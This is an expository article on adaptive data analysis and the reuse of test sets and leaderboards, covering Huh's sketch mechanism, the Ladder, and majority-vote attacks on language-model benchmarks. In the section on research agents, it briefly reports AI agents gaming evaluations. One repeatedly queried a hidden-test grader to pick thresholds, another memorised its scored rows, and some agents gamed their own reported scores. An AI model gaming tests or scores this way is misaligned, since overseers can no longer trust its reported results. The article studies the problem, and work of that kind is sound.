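If D gives weight to only d distinct points, a large enough sample contains each of them in nearly the right proportion. Statisticians often measure the gap between the sample and D by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. About d/ε² draws bring the sample within ε of D with constant probability, according to *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020). *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) notes that this distance also limits how much a function's average can differ between two distributions. For a query with values between −1 and 1, the difference is at most twice the distance. A sample close to D therefore gives accurate averages for every such query, however the analyst chooses them.

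The union bound gives concrete numbers. On any sample, the largest error occurs at some query that takes only the values −1 and 1, and d points allow only 2^d such queries. The probability that any query at all is off by α or more is therefore at most

2^d·exp(−α²n/2).

Records with six yes-or-no attributes have 64 possible values. With n = 10,000 and α = 0.1, the bound is below 0.4%, so the mechanism can answer any number of adaptive queries with exact sample averages.

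Each extra attribute doubles d and roughly doubles the sample this method needs. With twenty attributes, it would need about 145 million data points. Private multiplicative weights needs a sample that grows far more slowly with the number of attributes.

For exact sample averages, d needs to count only the points that D can produce. The encrypted attacks have 2000n such points, far more than the sample contains.

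### Dense distributions

Huh found a mechanism that works however many points D has, provided that both sides can draw from a known *reference distribution* R that is not too different from D. For a number θ between 0 and 1, D is θ-dense in R if every data point x satisfies

D(x) ≤ R(x)/θ.

The two distributions are identical if θ = 1, and if θ = 0.1, no point is more than ten times as likely under D as under R. For example, R might represent a simulation of a well-understood national population, and D might represent the people in it who attend a certain clinic. If at least a tenth of the population attends, D is 0.1-dense, no matter what determines who attends.

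The mechanism needs a lower bound on θ and a program that draws from R. It doesn't need any of the probabilities or the rule that decides who attends. With that rule, it could produce fresh points from D by drawing from R and discarding the people who don't attend, and the problem would be easy.

Labelled data with known features are an important example. Suppose a known program generates the features x, and an unknown function f gives each x a label of +1 or −1. Let R use the same features but choose each label by a fair coin flip. A correctly labelled point (x, f(x)) is then twice as likely under D as under R, and a wrongly labelled point never occurs under D. So the condition holds with θ = 1/2 however complicated f is, even if a secure cipher computes the labels.

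### Old queries as a sketch of the data

Let r(x) = D(x)/R(x). In the labelled example, r is 2 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The true answer to any query q is the average of q(x)·r(x) over draws from R, so a mechanism with access to r could answer every query by sampling from R. Huh's mechanism uses the analyst's earlier queries to build an approximation w to r, called a *sketch*. For queries with values −1 and 1, it works as follows.

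1. Start with w = 0 and an empty list of queries.
2. When a query q arrives, draw many points from R and average q(x)·w(x) over them. This is the sketch's guess.
3. Compute the sample average q(S). If the guess is within α/2 of it, reply with the guess.
4. Otherwise, reply with q(S) rounded to the nearest multiple of α/2, and add q to the list. Add (α/16)·q(x) to w(x) if the guess was too low, and subtract it if the guess was too high.
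5. Once the list reaches a fixed maximum length, stop updating and reply with guesses only.

Unlike private multiplicative weights, which needs a weight for every possible data point, Huh's mechanism stores only the list of queries, from which it can compute w at any point it draws. (For queries with other values between −1 and 1, it compares the value with random thresholds and averages the resulting yes-or-no queries.)

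Suppose that the label always equals the first attribute, and the analyst asks about a classifier that predicts the label from that attribute. The query is +1 where the prediction is right and −1 where it is wrong, so its true average is 1. The sketch's initial estimate is 0, and the mechanism replies with the sample average, 1, and updates the sketch. With α = 0.1, the update raises the estimate for this query by only 0.00625. If the analyst keeps repeating the query, every reply is accurate, but the mechanism makes about 152 updates before the estimate reaches 0.95 and the mechanism can answer from the sketch alone.

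### Why the updates run out

We measure the distance between w and r by the average of (w(x) − r(x))² over R. Since w starts at 0, the initial distance is the average of r². This is at most 1/θ, because r never exceeds 1/θ and its average is 1.

Each update reduces the distance. The guess differs from the sample average by more than α/2, and the proof allows α/8 for the error in estimating the guess and another α/8 for the sample's own error. The guess therefore misses the true answer by more than α/4. Adding or subtracting (α/16)·q then reduces the distance by at least

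2·(α/16)·(α/4) − (α/16)² = 7α²/256.

The distance cannot fall below zero, so there are at most about 37/(θα²) updates, however many queries the analyst asks. Huh sets the maximum at about 128/(θα²), which allows for distributions that satisfy the density condition only approximately. For labelled data at α = 0.1, the two limits are about 7,300 and 25,600 updates.

### Why few updates prevent overfitting

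Suppose all the random choices of the analyst and the mechanism are fixed in advance. The sample can then affect the conversation only through the rounds in which updates happen, the rounded replies in those rounds and the directions of the corrections. Every other reply comes from the sketch and draws from R, so anyone with the list of updates could replay the whole conversation without the sample.

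With k queries and at most u updates, there are at most (24k/α)^u possible lists. The analyst's queries must therefore come from a collection that was fixed before the sample was drawn, with at most k queries for each list, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to the whole collection. The logarithm of the number of lists grows only with log k, because the exponent stays at u instead of growing with the number of queries, as it does with exact sample averages.

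The fixed maximum in step 5 keeps the argument from being circular. Without it, the limit on updates would depend on accurate sample averages, and their accuracy would depend on the limit. The maximum guarantees few updates in every run, so the sample averages are accurate with high probability. When they are accurate, the mechanism never reaches the maximum, so it never has to send a guess already found to be poor.

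The resulting sample size is of order

log(k/α)/(θα⁴) + log(1/β)/α²,

where β is the allowed probability of failure. For fixed θ, α and β, the sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of adaptive queries. Huh also proves that this logarithm is unavoidable. Even for queries fixed in advance and 2/3-dense distributions, a mechanism needs a sample of order log k/α². Whether an efficient mechanism can reduce α⁴ to α² is open.

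The constants in Huh's explicit bounds are large. For labelled data at α = 0.1 and a 5% failure rate, the bounds require about 6.3 billion points for a million queries and about 11 billion for a trillion. By extrapolation from the guarantee of Jung and colleagues, Gaussian noise would need only about 40 million points for a million queries. Huh's bounds require fewer points than Gaussian noise only when there are at least tens of billions of queries.

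Computing time is another obstacle. As Huh specifies the mechanism, each answer to a million queries takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ draws from R. (A tighter calculation would reduce this to a few billion, because the sketch's values never exceed about 160.)

Hardt and Rothblum's 2010 paper already contained an efficient version of private multiplicative weights for "smooth" databases, which are dense relative to the uniform distribution. Its accuracy guarantee covered only queries fixed in advance.

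### The cryptographic distribution is far from dense

The balanced attack of Nissim and colleagues must violate Huh's condition, and the definitions show by how much. In that attack D is uniform on m of the m·2^(2κ) possible data points, where κ is the length of a key. If R is uniform over all of them, each has probability 1/(m·2^(2κ)) under R, and therefore

θ = 2^(−2κ).

The sample bound is proportional to 1/θ. If κ = 1,700, as estimated earlier for a sample of 10,000, the bound exceeds 2^3400 points, so Huh's theorem gives no usable guarantee. This conclusion is an inference from the definitions, and on its own it covers only the uniform reference.

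The sketch fails on this distribution because a random string is almost never anyone's secret key, so the analyst's ciphertexts decrypt to meaningless values at points drawn from R. Recording one query therefore gives the mechanism almost no information about the next. With labelled data, half of the points drawn from R are points that D could have produced, and the mechanism can evaluate every query on them.

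More generally, the two theorems together imply that if the encryption is secure, no efficiently sampled reference can make most of the attack's distributions dense with a fixed θ, even if it uses the public sampler's code. If such a reference existed, Huh's mechanism would accurately answer all of the roughly n² queries for large n, which Nissim and colleagues proved impossible under the same assumption.

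Applying the mechanism to real data requires a source of reference points. Simulations and designed experiments may provide one, since the researcher controls how the features are generated. A public dataset is not enough by itself, because D may include points that the dataset lacks.

The condition can also be weakened in two ways. A few points may have very high ratios if the average of r² over R stays bounded. D need not be dense if some dense distribution gives nearly the same answers to every query the analyst might ask. For example, if each record has two parts and the analyst asks only about the first, the second can follow any distribution.

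### Analysts who forget or stop listening

Without any assumption about D, limits on the analyst's behaviour can also make the problem easier. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) models the analyst as having a memory, a list of numbers that changes after each reply and determines the next query. The paper studies two kinds of analyst whose memory limits how much they can adapt.

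A *progressive* analyst gives old information less and less weight. Formally, if two memory states are updated with the same reply, the distance between them shrinks to at most c times its previous value, for a fixed c < 1. The proof also assumes that memory has limited precision, as it does in a computer, so the effect of an old reply disappears completely once it falls below the smallest step that memory can record.

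For example, suppose that c = 1/2, memory records steps of 0.001, and changing a reply changes the memory by at most the same amount. Then only the last 11 replies can affect the next query. If the mechanism reports exact averages of queries with values −1 and 1, each query has at most (n + 1)^11 candidates, even after a billion rounds. With 30,000 data points and α = 0.1, the union bound covers about 10¹⁴ queries at a 5% failure rate. As in Huh's proof, the exponent, here 11, does not grow with the number of queries.

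A *conservative* analyst, by contrast, gives new evidence less and less weight. Gradient descent, the standard method for training models in small corrective steps, behaves this way when the steps shrink over time. If each step is 10% smaller than the last and memory again has a precision of 0.001, replies have no effect after about 66 rounds. The mechanism adds Gaussian noise, and the sample size it needs grows with the square root of the number of rounds that have an effect, here 66, and only logarithmically with the total number of queries. A similar result holds for constant steps if the function being minimised curves upwards strongly enough. Zrnic and Hardt offer this as one reason gradient descent overfits much less than its adaptivity would suggest.

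The majority-vote attacker is neither progressive nor conservative, because it gives the first reply as much weight as the 400th. But the definitions exclude such behaviour only when combined with the precision limit. Zrnic and Hardt prove that with unlimited precision, progressive analysts and those whose sensitivity to new replies shrinks can overfit as badly as any others, because old information can shrink in size and still be stored in ever finer digits.

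Hiding old replies from the analyst does not work either, because an analyst who sees only the last few queries and replies can copy older results into each new query and read them back later. The guarantees therefore depend on how the analyst's memory works, which a mechanism usually cannot check.

### Counting rounds from the analyst's code

If the analyst is a computer program, a tool can examine its code to bound how adaptive it is. AdaptFun, software by Liu and colleagues, builds a graph of the program's variables and connects two if one can affect the other, either directly or by deciding which branch runs. It also estimates how many times each line can run. It then bounds the number of adaptive rounds, which is the largest number of queries on any chain of dependence.

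One test program had 502 lines and made 326 queries. AdaptFun computed in just over a second that these form only 12 rounds. At α = 0.1 and a 5% failure rate, sample splitting needs about 1,900 points per part, so using one part per round takes about 23,000 points, while using one per query would take about 618,000.

The bound was tight for most of the 25 programs Liu and colleagues tried. An overestimate wastes data but does not invalidate the guarantee. For a loop that alternated between two branches, for instance, the tool counted about twice as many rounds as there were, because it assumed both branches could run every time. Three programs with several nested loops took too long to analyse, although a cruder version of the tool handled them quickly.

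Counting rounds doesn't help with gradient descent, because every step depends on the one before. In AdaptFun's analysis of logistic regression, k steps give k rounds. Zrnic and Hardt's conditions can cover this case because they measure how strongly a reply affects later queries, whereas AdaptFun records only whether it can affect them. Neither approach covers a researcher who looks at a graph and has a new idea, unless someone can describe how the researcher works as a program or as a process whose memory of earlier replies fades.

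### Correlated data

These guarantees all assume the data points are independent. Without independence, even one query fixed in advance can be impossible to answer. Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, give an example with two possible populations. In both, the sample consists of n copies of 1/2 with probability one half. Otherwise it consists of n copies of 0 in the first population and n copies of 1 in the second. A mechanism that receives copies of 1/2 cannot determine whether the true average is 1/4 or 3/4.

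In 2016, Raef Bassily and Yoav Freund proposed limiting the analyst to *concentrated* queries, which rules out such cases. A query is concentrated if its average over a fresh sample is within ε of its true average, except with probability γ. Queries fixed in advance are then easy to answer. Mechanisms that add noise to the sample average can answer about n adaptive queries, compared with about n² when the data are independent.

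Rapoport and colleagues proved that such mechanisms cannot do much better, even if the queries are as concentrated as Hoeffding's inequality guarantees for independent data. To construct a hard distribution, they divide the possible points into 1/ε groups and number the points in each group. They then generate a sample by picking one number at random and taking εn copies of the point with that number from each group. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.04, the sample contains 25 distinct points, each appearing 400 times.

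The analyst first asks queries that are randomly 0 or 1 within one group and 0 everywhere else. The sample average of such a query is either 0 or 0.04, so the query is always concentrated. But the analyst can still use the replies to identify which point of that group is in the sample, by computing scores like those in the fingerprinting attack. This takes about (1/ε²)·log(1/γ) queries. Under Hoeffding's inequality, log(1/γ) is about 2nε², so the factors of ε cancel and the total is of order n.

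That point's number identifies the entire sample. The last query equals 1 on the points with that number and 0 on all others, so its sample average is 1 and its true average is close to 0. It still counts as concentrated, because a fresh sample would almost never have the same number.

Rapoport and colleagues also give a simpler proof that Laplace noise, a standard alternative to Gaussian noise, nearly reaches this limit when ε is small. If ε is about √(log n/n), their mechanism answers on the order of n/log³n queries, while the attack needs on the order of n.

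The limit applies only to mechanisms that answer with the sample average plus independent noise. The hard distribution contains no secrets, so a mechanism given that distribution could draw a fresh sample for each query instead of using its original one.

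## What do these results imply for reused test sets and leaderboards?

A machine-learning leaderboard is an instance of the game. The hidden test set is the sample S, drawn from the population D. Each submitted model defines a query that equals 1 on the examples the model gets wrong and 0 on the rest. The leaderboard is the mechanism, and the score it publishes is its answer. The true answer is the model's error rate on fresh examples from D. Developers who adjust their models after seeing scores are adaptive analysts, even if they don't mean to mislead anyone.

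### The overfitting that did not appear

Statisticians advised researchers to strictly limit their use of test sets. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts that machine-learning practitioners reused them freely and the benchmarks still worked. Two studies from 2019 measured how well the benchmarks had held up.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures for finding and labelling images as closely as they could. Every model's accuracy was lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

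Later models generally lost less accuracy on the new test sets than earlier ones. Overfitting to the old test sets would explain a drop but not this pattern, because later models had more chance to adapt to the old images and so should have lost the most. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, ImageNet accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

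A new test set built this way never comes from quite the same distribution as the old one, so the cause of a drop in accuracy is not entirely certain. Kaggle contests largely avoid this problem because Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, which produces the scores entrants see, and a private part, which decides the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two sets of scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. One contest had 35,247 submissions and only 696 public examples. With exact scores, an entrant could have overstated accuracy there by ten percentage points using about 70 random submissions and a majority vote. Yet across the contests Roelofs and colleagues found little or no sign of overfitting, and even among the top submissions the effect was typically below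 one percentage point. The exceptions usually had tiny test sets or splits that were not random.

More recent contests look similar. According to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), public and private scores generally move in parallel, though with considerable variance. But entrants who focus on raising their public score can overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics contest with almost 2,000 participants in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one.

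### The Ladder

In 2015, Blum and Hardt offered an explanation for this reassuring record and a scoring rule, the Ladder, that makes the explanation precise. The Ladder handles each submission as follows.

1. Compute the model's error rate on the test set.
2. If it is below the published best by more than a fixed margin η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

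Error rates lie between 0 and 1, and each new best is lower than the last by at least η, so with η = 0.05 the published value can take at most 21 different values, however many models developers submit. As in Huh's proof, these changes determine everything the developers learned from the test set. For k submissions there are at most (4k/η)^(1/η + 2) possible histories of changes, so the test set needs to grow only with log k.

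For example, suppose the published best score must stay within five points of the truth over 65,000 submissions, with a 5% chance of failure. With a well-chosen margin, Blum and Hardt's bound for the Ladder requires about 460,000 test examples. Adding Gaussian noise to every score requires about ten million for the same guarantee. A thousand times as many submissions would raise the Ladder's requirement only to about 660,000.

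The Ladder is efficient, but it does not contradict the n² limit, because it solves an easier problem. It only has to track the lowest true error rate so far, and it gives most models no score of their own. If the best error rate is 10% and a developer submits a model that is wrong 40% of the time, the Ladder returns 10% again. A mechanism that gave that reply in the original game would lose. The reply is also of little use to someone running a majority vote, who needs to know which random submissions did slightly better than chance.

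In practice the rule has little effect on rankings. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality through a version of the Ladder that sets the margin from the standard error of each improvement. The top ten changed only by small swaps, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The guarantee weakens when one entrant holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the bound on the test set then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that leads to severe overfitting on small test sets. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) added randomness to the rule and reduced its error from about n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). Hardt showed that reducing the error further would also improve the best known results for general adaptive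 queries. Gribelyuk and colleagues have since improved those results, so this may no longer be an obstacle.

According to Blum and Hardt, the record is good because developers who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. They ignore most of the information in the exact scores.

### When many models can be the best

This explanation assumes that everyone ranks submissions by the same measure. Modern language-model benchmarks cover many tasks, and users differ in how much they care about each one. Allouah and Duchi studied benchmarks with d criteria that each user may weight differently. After each submission, the leaderboard must report the best weighted score so far for any weighting a user requests.

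For a fixed small error and failure probability, the theorem describes how large a test set must be in the worst case. If d is fixed, a size of order log k is still enough. The required size grows exponentially with d until d reaches a constant multiple of log k, when it is of order √k, the same as for k arbitrary adaptive queries.

Suppose model A has error rates of 10% on one task and 90% on another, model B has 40% on both, and model C has 90% on the first and 10% on the second. A user who cares only about the first task prefers A, a user who cares only about the second prefers C, and a user who weights them equally prefers B. Each model is best for some user, so a leaderboard that serves all these users has to reveal something about each model. Allouah and Duchi define the *frontier capacity* as the length of the longest possible sequence of models that can each become best in turn by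 a given margin. With one criterion and a margin of five percentage points, it is 21. With d criteria and a suitable fixed margin, it grows exponentially with d.

An analyst can use such a sequence to ask arbitrary queries. For the t-th query, the analyst submits a model with the t-th set of error rates, all shifted slightly by an amount that depends on the query's average. The shift is too small to change which model wins under the t-th weighting, so the new model has the best score under that weighting, and subtracting the known part of the score leaves the answer to the query. A leaderboard that reports only a best score therefore answers one adaptive query per submission. Steinke and Ullman's lower bound for mechanisms with unlimited running time applies, so this result needs no cryptographic assumption.

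With the margin available for large d, the translation can turn an error of ε in the leaderboard into an error as large as 192ε in the query, so the proof establishes the √k requirement only for leaderboards accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point. But the number of criteria need not be enormous. In a simulation by Allouah and Duchi, 36 criteria were enough to make each of 4,096 models the best in turn.

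The √k requirement remains even if the leaderboard names only an approximate winner and publishes no scores, because an analyst can compare a query with a model whose score is known and find the answer by binary search. Restricting the weightings helps. If users may look at only one criterion at a time, the frontier capacity grows in proportion to d, and the requirement reaches √k only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

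Allouah and Duchi also designed a *Frontier Ladder*, which keeps a model's results only if they beat the earlier ones by a margin under some permitted weighting. It adds noise to this comparison and to the results it releases. The sample size it needs grows with log k for fixed d, but exponentially with d.

### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi tested the weakness on archived results from four benchmarks with five to ten criteria. They ran their version of the majority-vote attack, in which random routers send each question to one of two existing models. They used a separate part of the data to look for a pair of models with complementary mistakes, then divided the remaining questions into a reused set that produced the feedback and a held-out set about twice as large.

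The experiments compared two kinds of feedback. Under *scalar* feedback, the leaderboard published a router's average score only if it set a new record. Under *Pareto* feedback, it published the router's results on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. The attacker had 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the other benchmarks. Each attack ran 250 times, each time with a new division of the questions.

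| Benchmark | Criteria | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The score gap is the largest difference during a run, in percentage points, between the best published score and the best score on the held-out questions. The table gives the 90th percentile of this gap over the 250 runs, so a typical gap is smaller. The final router, which follows the majority vote, counts as a false winner if it ranks first among the genuine models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. It did not rank first on the held-out questions in any run.

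The amount of feedback explains much of the difference. On HELM Capabilities, Pareto feedback revealed the results of about 1,018 random routers per run, and scalar feedback revealed about two. Scalar feedback still produced a false winner in nearly half of all runs. The scalar rule here had no margin and published any new record, however slight, so this result does not show a failure of the Ladder. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point, the false-winner rate on HELM Capabilities fell to 8.4% with scalar feedback but only to 66.8% with Pareto feedback. Larger margins reduced the rate further but also began to hide real progress.

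These attacks are deliberate and use up to 32,768 submissions, so they show what can be done with the feedback, not how developers use it. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. The 2019 studies cannot answer this either, because they examined single scores.

### Research agents and short descriptions

Researchers can study adaptive behaviour under controlled conditions with AI agents that develop models on their own, because each experiment can start with a new agent that has no memory of earlier runs. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses such agents to test whether successful strategies are too simple to carry much information about a test set.

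The agents, based on Claude Opus, worked on eight datasets that included census records, images and text. An explorer tried one model after another and saw each model's score on a validation set, which stood in for the reused test set. Whenever it reached a new best score, a second agent summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens, about one sentence. A third agent then tried to reproduce the result using only that summary and the training data. It came within 5% of the explorer's performance, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The explorers' validation scores stayed close to their results on held-out data.

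A short summary limits overfitting for the same reason a short Ladder history does. There are few possible summaries, so the union bound covers all of them. But the guarantee is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the bound for a 32-token summary allows an error of about 20 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues therefore treat summary length as a practical measure of complexity.

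They also replaced the explorer's score with one bit indicating whether the new model beat the best so far. The explorer did as well as with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. This supports Blum and Hardt's explanation, at least for these agents, since the exact scores seem to have added nothing useful. One-bit feedback also gives a usable guarantee. For 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 examples, the basic bound on the error is between 2.4 and 4.7 percentage points. The observed gaps on the five classification tasks were at most 1.9 points.

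When Bertran and colleagues instead gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Summaries of up to 128 tokens reproduced none of these 38 results but 58 of the other 64. Testing whether a short summary can reproduce a result therefore detects blatant exploitation, but these agents had much more access to the validation data than a leaderboard gives.

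Other agents have overfitted with less encouragement. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that called the hidden-test grader 128 times in a loop and kept the decision thresholds that scored best. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two agents worked in the same loop on recordings of Quran recitation. One used only general solutions, even when they lowered its score, while the other memorised the rows it was scored on. A single paragraph telling the agents about a held-out set stopped the memorisation.

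*AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the share of contests where agents won medals was 9 to 13 percentage points higher when the experimenters chose the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score. It attributes the difference partly to reuse of the validation set and partly to agents gaming their own reported scores. Some of the difference must also come from choosing and grading submissions on the same test data, so it overstates the harm from reuse.

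### Tuning on the test set

A more ordinary form of reuse is to choose a model's hyperparameters, such as its learning rate, by their score on the test set. Textbooks forbid this, but Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert point out in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) that several widely used image and language models were tuned on the data used to report their results. To measure the effect, they trained 36,000 models, using eight architectures on each of five benchmarks. They did 30 runs per architecture, each with a new split of the data and 30 random settings. In each run, they compared the setting that scored best on the validation set with the one that scored best on the test set.

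Tuning on the test set raised the reported accuracy in all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark. The average gain was between 0.08 and 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and between 1.3 and 2.8 on RTE, a small language task. In 35 of the 40 cases, the gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs. When every architecture was tuned on the test set, the top-ranked architecture never changed, and only two neighbouring pairs swapped places across the five benchmarks. But when only one architecture was tuned on the test set, it gained at least one place in 18 of the 40 cases.

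This is good evidence about a common practice but a weak test of adaptivity. The 30 settings were random and did not depend on earlier scores, so the only adaptive step was choosing the winner. The classical union bound already implies that, on a large test set, the best of 30 such scores cannot be far from its true value. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that methods that learn from earlier scores could overfit more.

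### What carries over from the cryptographic theorems

The theorems about encrypted queries also apply to leaderboards, because any statistical query can be converted into a classifier. In a construction by Allouah and Duchi, each data point z comes with a coin flip r, which serves as the correct label, and a random number u between 0 and 1. The classifier predicts the opposite of r if u is at most (1 + q(z))/2, and predicts r otherwise. Its error rate over the population is (1 + q(D))/2, so a leaderboard that scored every such classifier to within 0.05 would answer every query to within 0.1.

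The theorem of Nissim and colleagues implies that, under its public-key assumptions, no efficient scoring rule can accurately score many more than n² submissions for every population and every developer, even if the developer starts with no private knowledge. Adding noise or changing the formula cannot remove this limit as long as every model receives an accurate score.

The theorem doesn't predict what will happen on ordinary leaderboards, because nobody trying to classify photographs would submit models built from ciphertexts. Even the Kaggle contest with 35,247 submissions and 696 public examples stayed well below n² submissions, which would be about 484,000. At that scale, a majority-vote attack is the more immediate danger.

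An organiser who wants a guarantee beyond n² submissions has to publish less, as the Ladder does, or assume something about the population, as Huh does. Evidence about how developers usually behave can justify trusting a particular leaderboard, but it doesn't protect against a developer who tries to defeat the leaderboard.
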